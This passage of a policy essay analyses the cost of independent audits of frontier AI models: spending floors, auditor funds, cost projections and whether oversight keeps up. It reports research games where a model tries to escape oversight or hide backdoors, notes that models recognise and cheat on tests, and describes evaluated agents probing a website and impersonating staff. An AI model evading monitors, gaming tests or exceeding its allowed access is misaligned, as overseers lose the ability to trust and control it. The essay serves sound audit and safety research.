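In the table, 0.5% of R&D compute and 5% of the final run give the same amounts because each developer's final run is 10% of its R&D compute. For a real company, the two could differ a lot. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year covered by its filing, so 0.5% would be $705,000. Its final runs were an unusually large part of that spending, and 5% of their cost would be $1.6 million.

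Basing the minimum on R&D compute removes the incentive to split a model into versions, because the total stays the same. It also suits audits during training, which are needed to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in.

Only the developer's internal records can show whether it has complied. Checking them would require at least an AAL-2 audit, and the auditor might not be free to publish the result.

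Relabelling would be a serious problem. If a developer already uses 1% of its R&D compute to test how well its models write code, it could relabel half of that compute as capability evaluation and meet the 0.5% minimum without running any extra tests. Monitoring alone could far exceed the minimum. OpenAI estimates, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run them. If the monitored work made up 30% of R&D compute, monitoring would add compute equal to 6% of the R&D total, or 12 times the minimum.

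Monitoring is valuable, and a law could reasonably require it, but it would need to be counted separately. An outside auditor would also have to decide which tests count, because the developer has an interest in a broad definition.

### A fund for outside auditors

A government could collect money from developers and pay the auditors itself, instead of telling developers how much to spend. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator, at least $84 million a year. The table assumes that ten frontier developers of the same size pay for a fund this large in proportion to their R&D compute. A flat fee of $8.4 million per developer would be over 17 times what the small developer spent on its final run.

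A fund of $84 million would cover seven of the middle audits, or 49 if each included only one feature dictionary. CAISI could afford fewer, because its budget also has to cover research and advice to the government. Companies have given smaller sums voluntarily. OpenAI granted $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute for independent research on alignment in general, rather than auditing specifically.

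This design is by far the easiest to verify, since it only requires checking that the payment arrived. It also prevents idle runs and relabelled product tests, because the developer no longer chooses what to buy.

The developer can still restrict access. In the earlier example, connection limits meant an evaluator could use only about $2,200 of a $1 million compute grant before release. A developer might also pay the levy in credits for its own models. If credits with a list price of $8.4 million cost it half that to supply, it would in effect pay half the levy. A fund therefore needs rules on access and testing time, and should preferably be paid in cash.

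A fixed budget can also run out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Under such a rule, CAISI's capacity would limit how many models were tested. If the fund could pay for 49 audits a year and ten developers each submitted ten versions, about half of the versions would be released untested.

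### A schedule tied to abilities or use

How much auditing a model gets could depend on how dangerous it is and how many people use it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that outside scrutiny increase with risk and that governments test the most advanced models before release. Brundage and colleagues would likewise reserve the more expensive assurance levels for greater risks, or for cases where a company could gain a lot by cutting corners.

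The schedule in the table requires $20,000 for a model with ordinary abilities and few users. It requires $1 million if the model can give real help with hacking or has over 10 million users, and $20 million if both are true. If the small developer's model turned out to be good at hacking, its minimum would rise to $1 million, twice what the model cost to train.

The difficulty is that someone has to test the model before they know how much testing the law requires. Suppose a 20% success rate on hacking tasks counts as real help. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A developer with many users could choose the smaller budget, stay below the threshold and save $19 million. The schedule would therefore have to set the token budget for this first test, and an outsider should run the test.

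User numbers are easier to check, at least for a company that already reports them to investors. But a developer with 12 million users could split them between two versions of a model and keep each below the limit. The schedule would therefore have to count users across all closely related models.

### A required result

The last two rows of the table list proposals that set no budget. A developer would instead have to show that a model rarely fails, or that more testing would reveal little more about its abilities. The developer could use any method, and would save money by choosing a cheaper one.

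A limit on the failure rate would be very hard on small developers. If the limit were one failure in a million conversations, they would need to run as many tests as a frontier developer, 3 million. A fairer rule would allow a higher rate for a model with few users, unless each failure could do great damage.

Spot checks would reveal little about whether the claim was true. Suppose the model actually fails once in 100,000 conversations, ten times the permitted rate. An auditor who repeated 3,000 of the tests would have only a 3% chance of seeing a failure. The auditor would do better to inspect the complete logs and have a different judge score a random sample of transcripts. This could at least show that the tests took place and that the developer's own judge did not overlook obvious failures.

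Splitting a bad model into versions could give it more chances to pass by luck. If the limit is one failure in 1,000, a model that fails at exactly that rate has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If a developer submits 14 almost identical versions of that model, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. To prevent this, developers would have to register tests in advance, and a failure in one version would have to count against the others.

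Testing until scores level off takes much less compute in the table, which assumes that the frontier model stops improving at 400 million tokens per attempt and the small model at 5 million. AISI's minimum informative budgets work this way. The rule adapts to each new model, and an auditor can verify the result by rerunning some of the tasks. But a developer could use a poor scaffold that gets stuck early, making scores level off long before the model reached its limit, so auditors would have to use their own.

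The rule also needs a maximum, because some models may keep improving for longer than anyone can wait. At 10 billion tokens per attempt, the test would cost $9.4 million, which a frontier developer could afford, but one attempt would take 230 days at the writing speed assumed earlier.

### The case for a floor

A minimum would protect auditors' compute from colleagues who want it. When OpenAI's superalignment team asked for more compute, the decision lay with the leaders who were also responsible for the company's products. The team had been promised a 20% share, but the promise had no schedule or clear definition of what counted, and nobody outside the company had a right to see the accounts. A law could set a schedule, define what counts and give outsiders that right, so the team's experience doesn't show that minimums don't work.

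A legal minimum also makes auditing less costly for developers who are racing each other. Suppose two rivals are ready to release similar models. An audit would take each a month and $11 million, and whoever releases a month earlier takes $50 million of business from the other. If only one audits, it loses $61 million, but if both have to, neither gets ahead and each loses only $11 million. This assumes the law covers both rivals, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, notes that it may be difficult to get Chinese developers to cooperate.

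Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit industry, argues that rules also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. At the salaries assumed earlier, a team of six for four months costs $800,000 and one person for three weeks costs $23,000. The White House accord gives a company no reason to pay for the team. A minimum would rule out the cheapest offers, but an auditor could still charge more for the same poor work.

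A rule such as "five percent of the final run" is less simple than it sounds, because the law would also have to define the final run, related versions, legitimate tests and the price of the developer's own chips. Only the fund is both simple and easy to check, but it depends on separate rules for access.

### The case against a floor, and some replies

A spending minimum rewards developers for spending money, regardless of what they find. A developer that finds a serious flaw with a $2 experiment would still have to spend almost all of its required $25 million, while another could meet the same minimum with idle runs that find nothing. A law could reduce this problem by letting an outside auditor direct the required spending, or by sending whatever the developer doesn't use to a common fund. But once outsiders control the money, there is little reason to calculate the amount separately for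 each model, so a fund with guaranteed access looks better than a percentage.

Money also doesn't affect what happens after an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing needs measurement standards, ways to report failed checks and a duty to fix faults, or it could become a "checkbox exercise". Her warning is a good reason not to rely on a minimum alone, but it applies just as much to audits without one, including those Illinois will require.

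Any fixed minimum may soon be out of date. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even the threshold for which models to cover is unsettled. Illinois uses 10²⁶ operations, while Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed mandatory testing from 10²⁵.

Legislators could leave the numbers to a body that revises them every year. According to Rubio-Licht, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body for testing models, an idea that grew out of a proposal modelled on the US financial industry's self-regulator. An industry body could act faster than a legislature, but the companies would help set their own minimum. A government agency would be more independent, if it could hire enough people who understand the tests.

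A percentage minimum is hardest to apply to small developers. Desai warns that assurance will leave gaps in the market if it is too expensive for smaller companies. A percentage reduces what a small developer has to spend, but it doesn't reduce the time an auditor needs to understand the model, which is why staff account for $23,000 of the $24,000 in the cheapest audit above. If the law counted only compute, that audit would reach 0.2% of the final run, and the developer would have to spend another $23,000 on compute whether or not it was useful.

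Most proposals exempt small companies. Anthropic's would cover only developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, and Illinois has a similar revenue limit. The small developer in the table would be far below both, and its model would be trained with less than a twentieth of the compute in Anthropic's threshold.

An exemption solves the cost problem but also exempts small models that can do serious harm, such as one that has learned to hack by imitating a larger model. A fund could also pay for audits of those models. Giving 100 small models the cheapest audit would cost $2.4 million in total, less than 3% of the $84 million.

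## Whether auditing can keep up as models grow

Whether an audit that costs 2% of a training run in 2026 will still be affordable in 2031 depends on which grows faster, the cost of auditing or the cost of training. If the first grows by a factor of g each year and the second by a factor of h, the audit share after t years is

share(t) = share(0) × (g ÷ h)^t

Small differences add up. If g is 20% larger than h, the share grows 2.5-fold in five years.

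### How fast each side is growing

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Two of its other estimates imply roughly the same growth, about 3.4-fold, because training compute grows fivefold a year while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing power each year. The older Epoch AI study estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The newer estimate is above that range, so growth may have sped up since.

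Whether auditing is compared with training costs or with total compute spending affects the trend in the ratio less than its level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that total compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, close to the growth in training costs.

The compute needed for auditing depends mainly on the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's estimate three months earlier was eight months. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months. The security firm Lyptus Research, which tested models alongside ten professional hackers, estimated 5.7 months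 for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

All of these could be too slow. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above AISI's trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether they were the start of a faster one. AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

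### Projecting the cost of capability evaluations

The number of tokens an agent needs grows as the length of the task to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If horizons, the length of task agents can complete, grow 5.9-fold a year and evaluators lengthen their tasks to match, tokens per task grow between 3.5-fold and 5.9-fold. Training costs grow 3.5-fold, so the share for these tests rises by anywhere from nothing to about two thirds each year.

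The table starts from the five sets of capability tests in the middle audit, which cost $234,000, or 0.047% of a $500 million training run. It assumes that the number of tasks and attempts stays fixed and that the newest model always costs the same per token.

| Time horizons double every | Yearly growth in tokens per task | Share after five years if training costs grow 3.5-fold a year | Share after five years if training costs grow 2.4-fold a year |
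|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 2.8 to 4.3 times | 0.01% to 0.13% | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| 4.7 months (AISI) | 3.5 to 5.9 times | 0.04% to 0.6% | 0.3% to 4% |
| 2.9 months (AISI's trend, 60% steeper) | 7.3 to 17 times | 1.8% to 125% | 12% to 830% |

In the middle row, capability tests still take little compute. The bottom row mainly shows how sensitive the result is to the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every 2.9 months for five years, it would grow from 14 hours to about 10,000 working years, and nobody would build tests that long.

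The projected growth in training costs is also hard to believe. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a $500 million run would cost $263 billion after five years. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year already, so training costs will probably have to grow more slowly at some point. If they only doubled each year while horizons kept growing at AISI's rate, the tests would reach 0.7% to 10% of the cost of the run. But horizons would probably grow more slowly too, because part of the progress comes from larger training runs.

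### Why cheaper AI helps less than it seems

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

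If audits became cheaper at that rate, even tests whose token use grew 5.9-fold would cost less than half as much each year. But the saving goes to people who need only last year's abilities, and an auditor has to run the model that is about to be released, which is usually among the most expensive to use. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model has just reached it and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so the fastest savings come soon after the audit is over.

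Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *The Price of Progress*. They combined Epoch AI's records of the tokens that models used on three benchmarks with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the best model on the same benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold. Both can be true because the best models use many more tokens. If the price of a given amount of work falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much work, the better score costs 10 times as much as the old one did.

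Dividing 3 to 18 by the growth in training costs implies that the audit share changes by a factor of 0.9 to 5 a year. This range is wider than the one from time horizons and includes most of it. It is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the upper end in particular could be due to chance. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, stayed roughly the same over the period, although running it on a few models cost thousands of dollars.

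The table is based on a constant price per token, but that price could rise or fall. Gundlach and colleagues assume a model's size grows as the square root of its training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, models become 2.2 times as large each year, while chips become only 1.49 times as cost-effective, so a token from the newest model would cost 1.5 times as much each year. Over five years, that would raise the upper end of the middle row's range from 0.6% to 4.7%. However, prices per token have generally fallen, partly because of better software and competition.

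Cheaper AI also gives auditors more work. With a newer, cheaper model, an ordinary criminal may be able to afford an attack next year that only a government could afford this year. An audit's token budget will soon be too small if it is based on what attackers can afford on release day.

### What would break the projection

Auditors are likely to run out of time before they run out of money. At the writing speed assumed earlier, an attempt can use 1.2 billion tokens in four weeks, which is about the minimum time that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. If attempts start at 50 million tokens and grow 3.5- to 5.9-fold a year, they would reach that limit in about two to two and a half years. After five years at the lower growth rate, one attempt would take a year and a half. Faster chips would help, as would dividing the work among copies of the agent where possible.

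Human baselines also become more expensive as tasks get longer, and expert time doesn't get cheaper. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. If the length of task that models can complete keeps growing 5.9-fold a year, it will go from 14 hours to about 480 in two years. Having three people attempt each of 78 tasks of that length would cost about $11 million at $100 an hour. Each attempt would take three months of full-time work, so an evaluator would have to start before the model existed.

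The tests may therefore stop growing because nobody has longer tasks. AISI's set has six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Axios reports that Cisco built its own hacking benchmark for its new security models because it could not find one that was good enough. If an evaluator keeps using an old test, its audit share will fall, but it will also learn less and less from the test.

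A better reason to think costs might grow more slowly is that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than their predecessors. If this became true of tasks in general, a task of a given length would take fewer tokens each year, and the projection would be too high. The improvement is uneven so far, since newer models do worse than older ones on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, according to AISI.

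Forecasting could save even more compute, because an evaluator who could predict the result at 50 million tokens from runs of 5 million would need only a tenth of the tokens. AISI is developing such methods but lists their reliability as an open question. Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a forecast based on older models would tend to underestimate newer ones, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

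Finally, an auditor may need to know only whether a model has crossed a fixed danger level. If the feared ability is a 20-hour attack on a company network, the auditor doesn't need to test the model on 200-hour tasks, so auditing's share of compute falls as training compute grows. This works until a model succeeds at the test tasks. The developer can then no longer argue that the model is too weak to do the damage, and has to show that it won't do it or that safeguards would stop it.

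### Dictionaries and rare failures

A feature dictionary of fixed size takes a shrinking share of training compute, so auditors can build larger ones each year. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, the growth is split evenly between a larger model and more training text, and the model becomes deeper and wider in proportion. OpenAI's scaling results imply that an auditor could then nearly double the number of features in each dictionary every year without raising the share.

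That may not be enough, because a dictionary that starts with 16 million features would take over six years to reach a billion, and by then the model would presumably contain more concepts than it does now. If the number of concepts more than doubles each year, dictionaries will cover a shrinking fraction of them unless auditors use a growing share of compute or find a more efficient method.

The cost of auditing for rare failures depends on how many conversations the model has and how many failures the developer will accept. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If conversations grew at that rate and the developer accepted the same number of failures each year, the number of tests it had to run without seeing a failure would also grow 4.6-fold a year. Three million tests at $25 each would cost 15% of today's training run, and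 the larger number needed after five years would cost 59% of a training run at that time. If the developer instead accepted the same failure rate, it could keep running three million tests, which by then would cost only 0.03% of the training run, but it would have 2,000 times as many failures.

Some of the new capacity will go into longer tasks instead of more conversations. That reduces the number of tests but makes each one use more compute, and a failure in the middle of a month's work may do more harm than a bad answer in a chat.

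### Overseeing a model that is more able than its auditor

These projections assume that a test gives a reliable answer if the evaluator spends enough compute on it. That assumption becomes doubtful when a model is better at hiding flaws than its auditors are at finding them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the difference in ability between a model and its overseer.

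They had language models play games in which one player, called Houdini, tries to escape oversight and the other, called the Guard, tries to prevent it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Here p is the Guard's chance of winning, and H and G are the two players' ratings in that game. A player rated 400 points above its opponent wins 91% of the time. Each model received one rating as Houdini and another as Guard. Engels and colleagues then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

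The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if Houdini were 400 points above the Guard in general ability. The estimates already assume the best use of chains of overseers.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | as five villagers, find the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
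| Backdoor Code | notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

At this gap, oversight nearly always fails in three of the four games. In Debate it succeeds about half the time, but a judge could do that by tossing a coin, so oversight is nearly useless there too.

These percentages are rough. The 14 models in the study had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that became deceptive through training may behave differently. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the escapes took place only in a story written by another model.

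The slopes are more encouraging. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, performance rose faster with model capability for the Guard than for the Houdini. In Backdoor Code, it rose faster for the Houdini, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

### Chains of overseers

If the gap is too large for one step, a trusted weak model could check a slightly stronger one, which could then check a stronger one still. When ability helps both sides equally, the chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is

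P(n) = (1 + 10^((d + Δ ÷ n) ÷ 400))^(−n)

Δ is the total gap in general ability, and d is Houdini's advantage in the game over a Guard of equal ability. Dividing the gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose the total gap is 800 points and the game favours the Guard by 400 points, so d is −400. A single step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25%, and four steps 33%, which is the best possible result. With 20 steps, the chance falls back to 9% because there are so many opportunities to fail. In the most favourable cases that Engels and colleagues calculated, a chain raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. If the game favours Houdini, a chain lowers the chance of success, so one step is best.

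An evaluator therefore can't fix a large gap by buying more overseers. It would do better to fund research that increases the Guard's advantage in the game. In the example, raising that advantage from 400 to 800 points would increase the best success rate from 33% to 88%.

The process also has to work for every new generation of models. Engels and colleagues point out that the risk accumulates if a single failure means losing control permanently. With a 5% chance of failure per generation, the chance of still being in control drops below half after 14 generations.

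### What AI auditors cost and what they find

In 2026, several groups measured how well AI systems do parts of an auditor's job. *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models with planted flaws, tested the most relevant skill. Two other papers show how few resources some of the supporting work now takes.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 that checks benchmark tasks for faults. The agent cost 40 to 80 cents per task on six benchmarks, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The average of 60 cents would pay for 22 seconds of work by a person who earns $100 an hour. The cost is low mainly because most of the input is cached text, which the provider bills at a tenth of the usual price.

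An AI auditor's results would still need checking, judging by *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which tested several models on the similar job of finding faults in 50 biology tasks. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 45.8% of the known faults from the task definitions alone and 66.7% when it also received summaries of agents' attempts at the tasks. Some other models did no better or slightly worse with the summaries. Gemini reported 105 findings in total, which someone would have had to sort through. Every model missed the same ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio", with or without the summaries, so adding more auditors of this kind would not have caught it.

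AuditBench's success rates averaged 35.5% with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, but they varied widely between behaviours. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent transcripts from Petri, the automated red-teaming tool, its overall success fell slightly to 30.9%. But the agent recognised models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its successes on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Combining different methods may therefore work better than repeating the best one.

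Repeating the runs is cheap, however. If each run had a 17 in 64 chance of recognising the deferential models, ten runs would find the behaviour 95% of the time, for about $6. But each run ends with ten guesses and counts as a success if any of them is right, so the auditor would have 100 guesses, most of them wrong. Checking them all, at $2 for each follow-up experiment, would cost about $200, which is still trivial. Ten more runs do not help with behaviours that the agent almost never suspects.

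### Reasons to expect auditors to keep up

Auditing may keep up because better models make better auditors, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Three of the four oversight games also favoured the Guard as ability increased. Some of AuditBench's failures also look avoidable with a stronger agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent, based on the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to make good use of useful evidence its tools turned up. It used some tools too little, failed to separate evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

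Falling prices lower the cost of running the models that do the auditing, but do little to lower the cost of running the model being audited. A developer must test its newest model, but it can grade transcripts and sort findings with last year's models, which get cheaper every quarter. If AI could also write new tasks and estimate how long they take people, the cost of the most expensive parts of an evaluation might stop rising with the model's time horizon.

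That last step has not happened yet. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work in November 2026 and reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's work is close to what evaluators do, so human judgement will probably remain a bottleneck for some time.

### Reasons to expect them to fall behind

A pessimist would answer that as models become better auditors, they also become harder to audit. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, and they do work that people find harder to follow. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from developers, government, nonprofits and universities about how oversight could deteriorate. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces that work, notes that the safety of advanced AI depends heavily on the ability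 to audit, monitor and investigate it.

Models already recognise many tests, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that they increasingly cheat as well. Ahlqvist and colleagues, however, thought such gaming was still rare. Nobody has shown that awareness of tests makes today's audits worthless, but auditors can't count on audits remaining useful.

Outside auditors may fall behind first. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by six to seven months in hacking. At AISI's doubling time, the target's time horizon would be about 2.6 times as long as that of an auditor's open-weight model. Using the developer's own best model closes the gap, but it brings back the problem of shared blind spots and makes the auditor dependent on the developer.

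More capable target models are also harder to contain during testing, and the projection leaves out the extra resources this requires. In October 2026, agents in an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a box "that is secure against a thing that is much smarter than you."

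People cannot make up the difference by reading more. If a tenth of a 50-million-token attempt is new text, that text runs to about 3.75 million words. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take 250 hours and cost $25,000, compared with at most $60 for the attempt. Evaluators already have to rely on AI to choose what people read, and they will rely on it more as tasks get longer.

AuditBench probably provides the strongest evidence for the pessimistic view. Its targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, and the auditor was a newer and more capable model, yet average success on the hardest targets was 22.2%. The auditor of a frontier model won't have that advantage. Repeating the experiment with stronger auditors and stronger targets would show which side gains more from progress. At 63 cents a run, the auditor's output for 16 runs on each of 56 models would cost less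 than $600.
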